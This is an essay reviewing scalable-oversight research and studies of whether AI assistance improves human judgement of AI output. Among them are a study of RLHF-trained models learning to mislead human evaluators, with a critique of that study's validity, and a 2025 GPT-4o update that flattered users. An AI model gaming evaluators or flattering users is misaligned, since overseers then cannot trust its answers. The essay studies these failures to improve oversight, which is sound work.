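# Does AI assistance make weak human evaluators good enough to oversee stronger AI?

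## The question, and how to measure whether help is enough

Scalable oversight is the branch of AI safety research that looks for ways to let people supervise AI systems that are better than they are at the task. Most proposals give those people help from an AI, such as a list of possible flaws, a set of sources, or a chatbot to question. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes the goal as supervision that stays reliable after models reach roughly human level. The evaluator is the person who decides whether an AI output is right or acceptable, called a "rater" in labelling studies and a "judge" in studies of debates between AI systems. Experiments can test whether AI help makes a weak evaluator good enough, but only after researchers define "good enough".

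### Why AI training still needs people's verdicts

Developers turn a raw language model into an assistant partly by rewarding some answers over others. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate or compare a sample of the model's outputs. Developers then train a separate reward model to imitate those ratings, and adjust the assistant until its answers score highly with the reward model. The assistant therefore learns from people's habits of judgement, including their mistakes.

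Testing also depends on people. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 lists preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing as work done by the company's paid crowd workers. AI raters now do some of this work, but someone has to decide whether they are right. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) says that oversight "bottoms out in human judgement".

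That judgement has limits. *AI alignment is a human problem* (Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues) names five bottlenecks in human supervision, and two get worse as outputs get longer and harder: people have limited attention, and they cannot verify what they lack the expertise to follow. In an experiment in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), hired readers had three minutes to choose between two answers to a question about a long passage, given a model's argument for one of them. Even before the model had gone through RLHF, they chose wrongly on 41 to 43% of items; guessing would give 50%. Students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge a program and were wrong about 31% of the time. In a pilot, evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, while the benchmark uses about 34. The researchers chose those time limits,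 so the figures do not show how well people would do with more time, but paid rating at scale has similar limits.

### What scalable oversight proposes

The proposals share the idea that if a weaker supervisor can judge a stronger system accurately, those judgements can be used as feedback to improve the system, which can then help with harder judgements. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes one version, recursive reward modelling, in which models trained on human preferences help give feedback to the next, more capable models. In other proposals, a model writes a critique of an output for the evaluator, or two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a person picks the winner.

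The term "scalable oversight" covers two different problems. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), the older definition, from 2016, concerned making good use of limited human oversight, while Bowman and colleagues' definition concerns systems that may outperform us. A person could be able to judge each output and still have too many to read. Google DeepMind researchers introduced the term "amplified oversight" to avoid this ambiguity, as Jain, Bridgers and colleagues explain in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025). The relevant problem here is the capability gap, meaning how much better the AI is than the unaided evaluator. *Comprehension Audits* also reports no documented case of a frontier laboratory using scalable oversight protocols in production, so the main public evidence comes from experiments.

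### Doing the work and judging the work

Studies of people using AI at work often find that it improves the performance of the least skilled workers most, narrowing the gap between them and the best. An evaluator facing a stronger AI is somewhat like an unskilled worker. This gives some hope that AI assistance might also bring novice evaluators close to experts, so that people could go on supervising models well beyond their own ability.

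AI assistance can improve people's work without improving their judgment. If a support agent sends customers the replies an AI suggests, the agent's work improves whenever the suggestions are good, even if the agent can't tell good suggestions from bad ones. Copying alone is enough to narrow the gap between weak and strong workers, because the weakest have the most room to improve. But an evaluator who copies contributes nothing. Approving every answer gives the training process no information about which answers to reward, and an auditor who approves everything lets through every fault in the system.

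The inference still has some value, because checking is often easier than producing. A reader who would never have found the decisive clause in a contract can usually understand it once an assistant points to the page. Such help might let a novice catch the AI's mistakes, but it might also lead the novice to adopt them, particularly when the assistant and the AI being judged are the same model and share the same blind spots. The average quality of the work doesn't show which of these happened, so researchers have to look at what happens when the AI is wrong.

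### Three bars for "enough"

"Enough" can mean at least three things, and it is worth giving each a name.

- **Improvement:** the person with help judges better than the same person without it.
- **Added value:** the person with help does better than a rule of accepting the AI's answer every time.
- **Durability:** the result holds when the AI grows stronger, or when its training rewards it for winning approval.

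Improvement is the easiest to show. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) pooled experiments in which people worked with AI systems on a task. They separated "human augmentation", where the pair beats the person alone, from "human-AI synergy", where the pair beats both the person alone and the AI alone. In scalable oversight the AI is normally stronger than the person, so the test for synergy is the same as the test for added value.

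Across 106 experiments, human-AI pairs on average beat the person alone by 0.64 on Hedges' *g*, which expresses a difference in standard deviations, but fell short of the better of the two working alone by 0.23. An update by the same team, *AutoAnalysis* (2026), covers far more studies, including some on generative AI, and finds the same pattern, with a gain of 0.53 over the person alone across 1,955 effect sizes and a loss of 0.35 against the better partner across 171. Only those 171 comparisons included the AI working alone, so most of this literature can't be used to tell whether the person added anything.

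Results varied widely between studies, and many of the tasks had little to do with oversight. Some of the variation depended on whether the person or the AI was stronger. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that, in the 2024 data, combining the two helped when the person was stronger (*g* = +0.46) and hurt when the AI was (*g* = −0.54). Scalable oversight is almost by definition about cases where the AI is stronger.

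Durability is harder to test because it concerns systems researchers do not yet have or training they have not yet done. The worry is that a model trained for approval can gain by being right or by seeming right, and it earns the same reward for either when evaluators cannot tell them apart. When Wen and colleagues tested this, their evaluators approved the model's answers more often after RLHF, by 6 to 14 percentage points depending on the set-up, but its accuracy barely changed. The share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose by about 24 points, and the share of faulty programs they accepted rose by about 18.

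Those numbers need care because Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found serious faults in the training. The reward model for the reading task never received the story, and the assistant received so little of it that roughly 86 to 88% of examples lacked the information needed to answer. A model trained this way can hardly learn to answer correctly, so it may learn to sound plausible instead. When they fixed one of the set-ups and used a newer base model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72% and the reward hacking disappeared. They did not repeat the part with human evaluators. The original experiment still shows people accepting more wrong answers from a model whose training favoured plausibility, but it is a poor guide to how often ordinary RLHF produces such a model.

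The critics accept that the underlying incentive exists, and it has affected production systems. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that flattered users and validated their doubts and anger. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a new reward signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks probably contributed. Trial users liked the update, and OpenAI launched it even though some expert testers felt that something was slightly off. The company began withdrawing it three days later. Clicks from users are a cruder signal than verdicts from paid evaluators, but every approval measure the company had favored the flattering update.

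### Splitting accuracy in two

A single accuracy figure hides most of what these bars ask about. The remedy is to sort the items by whether the AI got them right, and to score the person separately on each group. Write *a* for the share of items the AI gets right. Write *q*₁ for the person's accuracy on those items, and *q*₀ for the person's accuracy on the items the AI gets wrong. The last of these is the correction rate. Overall accuracy is then

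accuracy = *a* × *q*₁ + (1 − *a*) × *q*₀

An invented example shows why the split matters. The AI gets 80 of 100 answers right. A person working alone is right on 60 of those 80 and on 10 of the other 20. With AI help, the same person is right on 76 of the 80 and 4 of the 20.

| | Right where the AI is right (of 80) | Right where the AI is wrong (of 20) | Total right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 60 | 10 | 70 |
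| Person with help | 76 | 4 | 80 |
| Accepting every AI answer | 80 | 0 | 80 |

Accuracy rose by ten points, which meets the improvement bar, but the correction rate fell from 50% to 20%. With only the totals reported, the help would look like a success. Yet the final score is the same as the person would have got by accepting everything, and they now miss at least six errors they would have caught alone. This is over-reliance, which means following the AI when it is wrong, on items the person would more often have got right without it.

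The formula also says what added value requires. Compared with blanket acceptance, the person gains an item with each correction and loses one with each right answer overturned. The person comes out ahead only if

(1 − *a*) × *q*₀ > *a* × (1 − *q*₁)

In the example, the helped person corrects four of the AI's wrong answers and overturns four right ones, so the net gain is zero. If the AI improves until it has 95 of 100 right and the person's two rates stay the same, the person overturns nearly five right answers and corrects one wrong one, finishing almost four points below accepting every answer. To break even, the person would have to correct 95% of the AI's remaining errors. An evaluator whose performance stays the same can therefore fail the durability bar because the AI has improved.

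The correction rate means little without *q*₁ and the number of possible answers. On a question with two options, guessing yields 50%, and contradicting the AI every time yields 100%. Plain accuracy also counts all mistakes equally, whereas a safety team might accept overturning several harmless answers to stop one dangerous one. The split also requires an answer key, which experimenters have but someone supervising a system that is truly beyond them does not.

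### Complementarity and routing

Researchers use the term complementarity when a human and an AI do better together than either does alone. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) puts this in terms of error, requiring the team's error to be lower than both the person's and the AI's. This is possible when the two make mistakes on different items, because if they made the same mistakes, neither could correct the other's.

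The person and the AI can also answer separately, with a rule deciding whose answer to use for each item. This is called routing, or hybridisation in some papers. Often the rule sends the person only the items on which the AI's confidence is low. A perfect rule would pick the right answer whenever either the person or the AI had it. In the invented example, that would give 90 right answers with the unaided person (the AI's 80 plus ten corrections), but only 84 with the helped person. Help made the person more accurate but less useful as a partner, because their answers differed less from the AI's and so corrected fewer of its errors.

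The same thing can happen with real rules, which are far from perfect. Say the AI has low confidence on 30 of the 100 items and is right on 15 of those. If the unaided person gets 18 of the 30 right, routing them to the person raises the total from 80 to 83. If help makes the person follow the AI more closely on just these items, and they get 17 right instead of 18, the total falls to 82, even though the helped person scores ten points higher on the full set.

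It is hard to help people on low-confidence items. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, examined 122 items that their rule had sent to humans. The AI had answered 76 of them wrong. Showing people the model's two leading answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 points on the items where the AI was right. Where it was wrong, their accuracy went from 19.3% to 24.6%, a difference that could easily be due to chance, so there is no clear evidence that the help made people better at correcting the AI. People who saw the model's answers adopted wrong ones more often than not.

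Routing by confidence also misses the errors the AI makes confidently, and no improvement in the evaluator can fix this, because those answers are never sent to a person. In the invented example, the AI is wrong on 15 of its 30 doubtful items and on five of the 70 it answers with confidence.

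## Support agents and writers: the weakest workers gain most

The best-known example of the levelling effect, in which AI help raises weak workers more than strong ones, comes from customer support.

### A tool trained on the best agents

In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied 5,172 support agents working for a large company that sells business software. Most of the agents were in the Philippines and answered technical questions from small-business owners in the United States by chat. The AI tool, built on OpenAI's GPT-3, monitored each chat, suggested replies and linked to the company's technical documents. Only the agents saw the suggestions, and they could use, edit or ignore them.

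The company introduced the tool gradually, mostly during the autumn and winter of 2020–21, because only two people gave the training and the budget capped the number of users. The 1,636 agents who received the tool therefore got it at different times, even within the same team. This let the researchers compare the change in each agent's results after access with the change among agents who did not have it. The main comparison was not randomised, because managers decided who went first, but a small randomised pilot found an effect in the same direction.

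Access to the AI assistant raised the number of issues an agent resolved per hour by 15% on average. Nearly all of the gain came from agents finishing chats sooner and handling more of them at once. The share of chats they resolved rose by only 1.3 percentage points from a base of 82%, too little to distinguish from chance, and customer satisfaction stayed flat. In oversight, this kind of gain would help a rater who has too much to read, but would do less for one who cannot follow the material.

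The weakest and newest agents gained the most. The researchers ranked agents on speed, resolution rate and customer satisfaction before they had the tool. With it, the bottom fifth resolved 36% more issues per hour. The top fifth showed no significant change in output, and their resolution rates and satisfaction scores fell slightly. Agents in their first month gained 0.7 resolutions per hour, while those with more than a year's experience gained none. Agents with two months' experience and the tool did as well as unaided agents with more than six months' experience. Some of the gap between skill groups could have come from weak agents recovering from a bad spell and strong agents coming off a good one, but that would not explain why output also rose, though not significantly, in the top group.

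The training data may explain why weak agents gained most. The AI firm gave extra weight to top performers' conversations, so the tool's suggestions reflected their habits, such as how they calmed a frustrated customer or when they asked another question before offering a fix. These techniques were new to weak agents but already familiar to strong ones. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found that the messages of low- and high-skill agents grew more alike after the tool arrived, though they treat this as suggestive because the topics of the chats could also have changed.

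It also mattered that the suggestions were mostly good, though the evidence is indirect. Agents who followed them most closely in their first month gained close to 25%, against 10% for those who followed them least. The firm had trained the model further to reduce false or unprofessional replies, and the tool made no suggestions on topics where it had too little data.

Dang and Nguyen (2026), in *Verified, not generated*, argue that AI narrows gaps between users when someone else carries the "judgement burden", their term for the expertise needed to sort good output from bad, and can widen gaps when users must carry it themselves. They use this to explain the levelling studies, in which the AI either supplied know-how that weaker users lacked or did a task it could be trusted to do well. In their own study, a tutor checked AI-generated revision materials before a university economics class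 received them. The average gain was 2.34 marks out of 50, and about three-quarters of it came from the bottom fifth of the class. No group received unchecked materials, so the study cannot show that the checking helped. The argument still makes it harder to extend the levelling effect to oversight, where the evaluator's job is to judge the AI's answers. If an expert had already screened those answers, the evaluator would have little left to do.

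### Writing, problem-solving and code

*Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Noy and Zhang, 2023) reports an early laboratory experiment in which 453 college-educated professionals did two writing tasks typical of their jobs, such as press releases, short reports and delicate emails. After the first task, a randomly chosen half signed up for ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, and could use it on the second. Experienced people from the same occupations graded the work without knowing who had used ChatGPT. Access to it cut the average time by 40% and raised quality by 18%.

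ChatGPT also made results depend less on ability. An extra point on the first task was associated with an extra 0.41 of a point on the second without ChatGPT, but only 0.14 with it. With ChatGPT, people who had done badly at first improved by one or two points on a seven-point scale, while people who had done well kept their grades and saved time.

A third of the participants said they had submitted ChatGPT's first output unedited. Another 53% said they had edited it, but they were active for an average of only 3.3 minutes after pasting in the text, and those who worked on it longer got no better grades. Noy and Zhang also had ChatGPT's raw output graded, and on average it did as well as the work of the people who had used it. The professionals therefore added no measurable value to ChatGPT's output. The tasks also suited copying because they called for clear, fairly generic prose. They did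 not depend on precise facts, so a writer could submit a fluent falsehood with little penalty.

A more recent experiment used a task with more room for error. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026) asked 1,174 adults in Argentina to answer an email from a fictional boss. Participants had to use a short report, a chart and a table to work out what was going wrong in a business, then propose a remedy. Half of them, chosen at random, had an assistant based on GPT-4.1. The researchers compared people who had completed at least half of a post-secondary course with people who had not.

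Without AI, the more educated group scored 0.548 standard deviations higher than the less educated group. AI raised the less educated group's scores by 1.242 standard deviations and the more educated group's by 0.834, narrowing the gap to 0.139. The less educated group with AI scored well above the more educated group without it. One would want AI to help evaluators in the same way, but these participants produced answers and did not judge any. Among those who used the assistant, 64% pasted a full AI-written answer into their reply, and the rate was ten percentage points higher for the less educated.

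The evidence from software is weaker on this point. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) combines three field experiments covering 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed large company. Using GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as a developer types, raised the number of completed tasks by 26%, with a standard error of about 10 percentage points. At Microsoft, the only company with data on experience, output rose by 27 to 39% for newer staff and 8 to 13% for longer-serving staff, depending on the measure. The difference is in the expected direction but could be due to chance. There was clearer evidence that developers who had been less productive beforehand accepted slightly more of Copilot's suggestions, 25.9% against 24.2%.

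### How far copying alone would go

A simple model shows how much of this could happen without anyone's judgement improving. Let *s* be the share of items a person gets right alone, and *a* the share the AI gets right. With help, the person adopts the AI's answer on a share *d* of items, regardless of whether it is right, and otherwise answers as before. Their accuracy becomes

(1 − *d*) × *s* + *d* × *a*

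Subtracting *s* gives the change that help produces:

gain = *d* × (*a* − *s*)

The gain from AI assistance is largest for the weakest person, zero for someone as good as the AI, and negative for someone better. When the AI is wrong, the person can be right only on items where they did not follow it, so the correction rate is multiplied by 1 − *d*, where *d* is the share of items on which they follow the AI.

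Suppose an AI is right 80% of the time and two people each follow it on 60% of items. For simplicity, assume that each person's accuracy without the AI is the same whether the AI is right or wrong.

| | Novice | Expert |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy alone | 50% | 85% |
| Accuracy with help | 68% | 82% |
| Correction rate alone | 50% | 85% |
| Correction rate with help | 20% | 34% |

The novice gains 18 points and the expert loses 3, which narrows the gap between them from 35 points to 14, but both now catch far fewer of the AI's mistakes. Neither can meet the added-value bar in any useful sense, because an average of the person's accuracy and the AI's can never exceed the better of the two. The novice would score higher by accepting everything the AI produces, and the expert would score higher by ignoring it.

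If the novice could instead tell good answers from bad, and followed the AI on 60% of the items it gets right and none of those it gets wrong, the gain would be 24 points and the correction rate would stay at 50%. Blind following therefore delivers three-quarters of that gain. With an AI that is right 95% of the time, blind following gains 27 points and perfect discrimination gains 28.5. The better the AI, the less you can tell from a person's average score whether they can spot its errors.

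The model fits the experiments fairly well. It implies that the link between unaided and aided performance weakens by the same factor, 1 − *d*. Four-fifths of Noy and Zhang's treatment group used ChatGPT. If those users had all simply handed in its text, the link would have fallen from 0.41, its value in the control group, to about 0.08. The measured value, 0.14, is within the margin of error of that. In the Argentine experiment, the gap closed by three-quarters, so *d* is 0.75. Of the people offered the assistant, 84% used it, and almost all of those put at least some of its text into their answer. The formula also gives a decline for people who are better than the tool they follow, and quality did fall slightly among the best support agents.

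These results don't prove that people followed the AI blindly, since good judgement could also narrow the gaps. The support agents used only 38% of the suggestions they received, but that figure doesn't show whether they skipped the worse ones.

The model also holds effort fixed, but people with an assistant may try less. In *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes*, Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong (2026) analyse a mathematical model in which workers choose how hard to work. They show that when an assistant sometimes fails, making it more capable can lower average output, because workers reduce their effort and this loses more output than the assistant's good answers add. They also point out that the levelling studies mainly cover tasks the AI can already do.

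### What people keep when the tool is gone

Workers who copy AI suggestions might still learn from them. If they absorb the reasons behind good suggestions, they become more accurate on their own and should be harder to mislead. The support study offers a test of this because the tool sometimes broke down for minutes or hours. During these outages, agents who had been using it still finished chats 15 to 25% faster than before they first had access. They were barely faster when an outage came one month after adoption, but clearly faster after three months.

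The improvement appeared among agents who had followed the suggestions closely from the start, but not among those who had often departed from them. Brynjolfsson and colleagues think that agents learned by trying a suggested reply and watching how the customer responded. This counts against the bleakest reading of the levelling effect, in which workers only pass on text. But outages were rare, so the estimates are noisy, and the chats during them may have differed from other chats. The data also include each chat's length but not whether the agent solved the problem. Finally, a support agent soon finds out when a suggestion fails, because the customer still has the problem, whereas an evaluator who approves a wrong answer may never find out.

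Right after the email task, Cruces and colleagues had everyone answer questions about the same business problem without the assistant. Less educated people who had used AI scored 0.171 standard deviations higher than those who had not. More educated people showed no clear gain, and a gap of 0.200 standard deviations between the two education groups reappeared. The improvement came from a question about the root cause of the problem, which the assistant might already have told them, and not from the questions on reading the chart and recalling facts. The researchers say the gains "carry over" but avoid the word "learning", because nobody had to solve a new problem.

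They also split the people who had the assistant by how much help they requested and how long they spent on the task. Among those who asked for a lot of help, the quick and the slow wrote equally good emails. On the unaided questions, the slow group scored 0.732 standard deviations above people who had spent little time and asked for little help, while the quick group scored only 0.065 above them. A manager could not have told from the emails which of the senders understood the problem. People chose their own pace, so the extra time may not have caused the slow group's higher scores.

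Longer and harder tests have had mixed results. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) reviews several of them. In a high-school mathematics experiment by Bastani and colleagues, a standard chatbot raised practice grades by 48% but lowered grades on a later exam without AI by 17%. A version that gave hints avoided the loss. Autor and colleagues gave patent lawyers AI for three months and then took it away. Senior lawyers then did better than a control group. Junior lawyers showed no average gain, but more of them did either well or badly. The study closest to oversight is medical, because the doctors' task was to notice something. After AI-assisted colonoscopy came into use, doctors found a type of precancerous growth in 22.4% of unassisted procedures, down from 28.4%.

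Even real learning may not be enough if people go on following the AI. The novice in the table follows it on 60% of items. If they learned to answer every question correctly alone but still followed the AI that often, they would correct 40% of its errors, fewer than the 50% they corrected as an unaided novice. If they followed it 38% of the time, the support agents' average, their unaided correction rate would have to rise from 50% to about 81% for them to correct 50% of its errors when they see its answers. Skill protects against the AI's mistakes only if people also become choosier about when to follow it. In the support centre, agents at every skill level followed more suggestions as the months went by, including the best agents, whose work had slightly deteriorated.

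## Consultants and entrepreneurs: when users must judge the advice

The support agents' tool had learned from their best colleagues' chats, and its makers had tuned it to avoid false replies, so agents usually benefited from following it uncritically. People who use a general-purpose chatbot don't have these safeguards. Two large field experiments in 2023 gave management consultants and small-business owners access to GPT-4 and left them to judge which of its output was good.

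### Consultants inside and outside GPT-4's range

Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, tested GPT-4 with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. Each consultant first did a task without AI. The researchers then randomly assigned them to continue without AI, use GPT-4, or use GPT-4 after receiving videos and documents on how to prompt it. The consultants had reason to try because the firm would tell supervisors about the top 20%, and the bottom 5% would lose a form of recognition that counts towards bonuses.

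The "jagged frontier" of the title is the uneven boundary of what AI can do. Two tasks that look equally hard to a professional may fall on opposite sides of it. The researchers therefore designed one set of tasks that GPT-4 could do well and another that it would get wrong without careful guidance, and tested both beforehand. Each consultant worked on only one set.

The 385 consultants given the tasks that were easier for GPT-4 had to invent a shoe for a neglected market and plan its launch. This took 18 steps, such as listing ideas, segmenting the market and writing a press release. Graders who did not know who had used AI scored the answers from 1 to 10. The average score was 4.38 without AI, 5.68 with GPT-4, and 5.86 with GPT-4 and the prompting guidance. Consultants with AI also completed more of the steps and worked about 25% faster.

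As in the levelling studies, weaker consultants gained most. AI users who scored in the bottom half on the first task improved more than those in the top half, though both groups improved. The comparison follows only AI users from one task to the next, so some of the difference may come from low scorers who did unusually badly on the first task and would have improved without AI.

The other 373 consultants worked on a business case of the kind the firm uses in job interviews. They had to tell a chief executive which of the company's brands had the most potential for growth, using a spreadsheet and notes from interviews with company insiders. The spreadsheet looked complete, but the interview notes contained details that changed how to read it. GPT-4 tended to reach the wrong conclusion when given the instructions and all the material.

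| | Without AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct recommendation | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60% |
| Average time | 38 minutes | 31 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Coherence, out of 10 | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |

About 65% of consultants in the two AI groups combined were right, compared with 84.5% of those without AI. The abstract describes the AI groups as 19% less likely to give a correct solution, and Yao repeats that wording, but the body of the article shows that the 19 is a difference in percentage points. The relative drop is about 23%, and the share of consultants who got the case wrong more than doubled, from 15.5% to about 35%.

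GPT-4's natural answer to this case was wrong, so the figures come close to measuring a correction rate directly, though different prompts could have drawn different answers. Of the consultants working alone, 84.5% reached the right answer, compared with 65% of those using GPT-4. The earlier "following" model would give that 65% if 23% of consultants had simply taken GPT-4's answer. These were professionals working in their own field, and nobody required them to use what GPT-4 produced.

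In the main analysis, consultants who had solved the first case were about 11 percentage points more likely to solve the second, and those with a year or less at the firm were about 12 points less likely. Skill and experience therefore helped on the case, but these estimates pool consultants who had AI with those who did not, so they do not show whether either protected consultants against bad advice from AI.

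The prompting guidance may have hurt performance on the case. Consultants who received it spent the least time and did worst, although the gap between the two AI groups could be due to chance (p = 0.08). The same guidance had slightly raised quality on the shoe tasks, so learning to get good output from a model seems to be a different skill from learning when to doubt it.

The graders, some of them consultants at the same firm, scored each recommendation for coherence (how clear and persuasive it was) without knowing the right answer. Wrong recommendations averaged 5.3 when written without AI and 1.4 to 1.8 points more, or about 7, when written with it. Correct recommendations written without AI averaged just under 6, so a manager who went by the quality of the argument would often have picked the wrong brand. AI may not account for the whole increase in the scores of wrong recommendations,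 because some people who went wrong with AI would have been right without it, and they may be better writers than those who go wrong unaided.

These results come from a single case, which the researchers picked because GPT-4 would fail it, so the 19 points don't show how often AI misleads consultants in general. Nobody used AI on both sets of tasks, so the experiment also cannot show that success on easier work lulled people into trusting the model, a danger the researchers stress.

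### Business advice in Kenya

Unlike the consultants, who had one question to answer, small-business owners have to decide for themselves which questions matter, and a chatbot can give them dozens of answers. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2026), a randomly chosen half of 640 Kenyan owners received a GPT-4 business assistant that they could use through WhatsApp. The rest received links to business training guides, which owners rarely use. The businesses included farms, food stalls, clothes shops and internet cafés.

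The assistant answered each business question with three to five suggestions, and the owner could ask for more detail on any. Otis and colleagues told users that the advice might be wrong or unhelpful and urged them to think carefully about what to adopt. They asked all the owners about revenue and profits three times before the assistant was available and four times afterwards.

On average, the assistant had no statistically significant effect. Owners whose businesses had been performing below the median did nearly 10% worse with it than similar owners without it, while those above the median may have done over 15% better. After a correction for the number of effects tested, the loss remains significant (p = 0.02) and the gain falls just short of the usual threshold (p = 0.09), so the evidence for the loss is stronger. The assistant's effect also differed significantly between the two groups.

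There is little evidence in the messages that struggling owners asked worse questions. Below-median owners sent an average of 19 messages and above-median owners sent 16, and the median owner in each group received 15 pieces of advice. In a 2024 working paper on the same trial, Otis and colleagues trained a classifier to predict an owner's group from their questions. It was right 49% of the time, while always guessing the larger group would have been right 52% of the time. A classifier that used the assistant's replies did no better.

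The groups differed in the recent business changes they described in the surveys. Among low performers, 41% of those without the assistant mentioned discounts or advertising, and access to it raised that share by about 12 percentage points. There was no such rise among high performers. High performers with the assistant were more likely to credit it for a change, and their descriptions contained more unusual words, which suggests more specific ideas. In *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, published in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, the researchers describe an internet café owner who began renting out gaming accessories and a car-wash owner who introduced a new detergent and sold cold drinks to waiting customers.

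They attribute this to high performers choosing better from the mixture of good and bad advice that everyone received. Generic suggestions, such as cutting prices or advertising, are easy to understand and act on, whether or not they suit the business. Either one loses money unless it brings in enough extra sales.

In the appendix, however, high performers without the assistant mentioned discounts or advertising 55% of the time, slightly more often than low performers who had it. Such measures can't be bad for every business, so if they hurt the low performers, it must have been because those owners used them where they didn't fit. Nobody graded the individual suggestions, and the researchers describe their text analysis as exploratory. Struggling owners may also have recognised the better ideas but been unable to afford them, since an owner has to buy gaming accessories before renting them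 out. An evaluator of AI output needs no capital to reject a bad answer, so the Kenyan result would be less relevant to oversight if the owners lacked money rather than judgement.

David Holtz, one of the researchers, favours the second reading. "You need expertise as a complement to AI access," he told Columbia Business School, adding that human coaches might supply some of the missing expertise. The warning about bad advice was evidently not enough to protect the weaker owners.

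### Who sorts the good advice from the bad

These results differ from the levelling studies in how much the quality of the AI's output varies and in who has to check it. Dang and Nguyen separate these two factors in their account of the judgement burden.

In the shoe tasks, nobody screened GPT-4's output before the consultants saw it. The gap between stronger and weaker consultants seems to have narrowed anyway, because the output was good enough to use with little sorting of good advice from bad. In the support centre, the company and the tool's designers had done much of that sorting in advance. In the growth case and the Kenyan trial, the advice was uneven and users had to sort it themselves, and AI help either lowered performance or widened the gap.

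Oversight resembles the Kenyan trial more than the support centre, because the evaluator's job is to tell the AI's good answers from its bad ones. An assistant that helps with the checking does not remove this problem, because the evaluator then has to decide when to believe the assistant. Hiring expert checkers may not solve it either, since the consultants were already skilled at the kind of case they got wrong.

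Evaluators might do better than the Kenyan owners. An owner chooses among many possible changes, often with no way to look up which is best, and profits rise and fall for reasons unrelated to the advice. An evaluator often has a narrower question, such as whether a program works or a passage supports a claim, and help with that question can point to something the evaluator can check. In the growth case, consultants could check the decisive details in the interview notes. But consultants with GPT-4 spent less time on the case, and more of them missed what the notes implied.

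### Skill with the tool or knowledge of the subject

In *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, Anand and Idan (2026) point to "AI interaction competence", rather than subject knowledge, as what makes someone good at filtering AI advice. They use the term for the ability to get useful output from a model, filter and verify it, and refine the request.

They recruited 179 students at Texas A&M University, mostly engineers, to spend at least three hours a day for three days learning how large language models work. One group could use only the free version of ChatGPT, while the other could use anything except a language model, including textbooks, videos and other people. On the exam afterwards, the ChatGPT group averaged 56% of the available points and the other group 48%.

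Students' interaction competence, or skill at working with ChatGPT, significantly predicted how much they gained from it, while their grades and scores on an earlier test did not. Students who knew little about the subject could gain a great deal if they worked well with the model, but those who worked with it poorly gained much less. This offers some hope for oversight, because an organisation could teach novices to question a model far more quickly than it could turn them into experts.

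But the evidence for it is thin. Twenty people dropped out of the group without ChatGPT and nine dropped out of the group with it, and the analysis covers only those who finished. The paper is also inconsistent about how it measured competence. It lists competence among the students' self-assessments in one passage, but in another it describes the researchers inferring it from behaviour. The students were also using a language model to study language models, so those who were good with the tool may have started with useful knowledge that the first test missed.

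The finding that prior knowledge did not matter is also weaker than it sounds, because a non-significant result in a sample of this size does not rule out a real effect. Anand and Idan's exploratory analysis suggests that students who began with very little knowledge got no clear extra benefit from ChatGPT. They suspect that these students did not know what to ask or could not tell when an explanation was incomplete, which would mean that prior knowledge does matter.

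Their measure also combines prompting with verification, and the consultant experiment suggests the two should be measured separately. Guidance on prompting improved the consultants' shoe proposals but did not make them less likely to get the growth case wrong. The Kenyan trial provides some evidence that practice alone does not teach people to filter advice. About a third of the owners already used ChatGPT at least once a week, and the assistant's effect did not differ detectably between them and the rest, though frequent use is a crude measure of competence.

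Anand and Idan seem to have had more success when they gave some of the novices in the ChatGPT group a list of essential topics and an order in which to study them. These students averaged 45% in the exam, against 38% for novices without the list, and their scores were less spread out. The list seemed to help most where interaction competence was low. Both results are only weakly significant. An extra hour of study each day made no difference. With the list, an expert in effect took over part of deciding what to ask, as the tutor in Dang and Nguyen's study took over checking.

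### Decisions, content and the stronger partner

These trials mostly compare people who have AI with people who do not. A harder test for oversight is whether people with AI do better than the AI alone. In the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, people with AI did worse on average than whichever was better, people alone or AI alone. Pairing people with AI tended to produce losses in decision tasks, where someone picks an answer, and gains in creation tasks, where someone produces open-ended content such as text.

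Vaccaro and colleagues suggest a reason. In most of the decision experiments, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and the person usually had the final say, so the person could improve on a stronger AI only by knowing when to overrule it. In creation tasks, the two can contribute different things. Even work that calls for human insight involves much routine drafting, which the AI can do while the person supplies the insight.

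Judging an AI's answer is usually a decision task, the kind on which human-AI combinations have done worst, because the evaluator accepts or rejects the answer or picks the better of two. The consultants' results fit this pattern, since those using AI wrote better shoe proposals but made worse recommendations. These results can't confirm the pattern, because the researchers chose the tasks according to whether GPT-4 could do them, which could also explain the difference.

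The relative strength of the two partners also matters, but its effect depends on whether the pair is compared with the person alone or with the better partner. *AutoAnalysis*, the October 2026 update of the meta-analysis, found that relative strength was the strongest predictor of whether AI improved people's performance. Pairs beat people working alone by a wide margin when the AI was stronger, but not when the person was. Compared with the better partner working alone, however, pairs in the 2024 data did worse when the AI was stronger and better when the person was.

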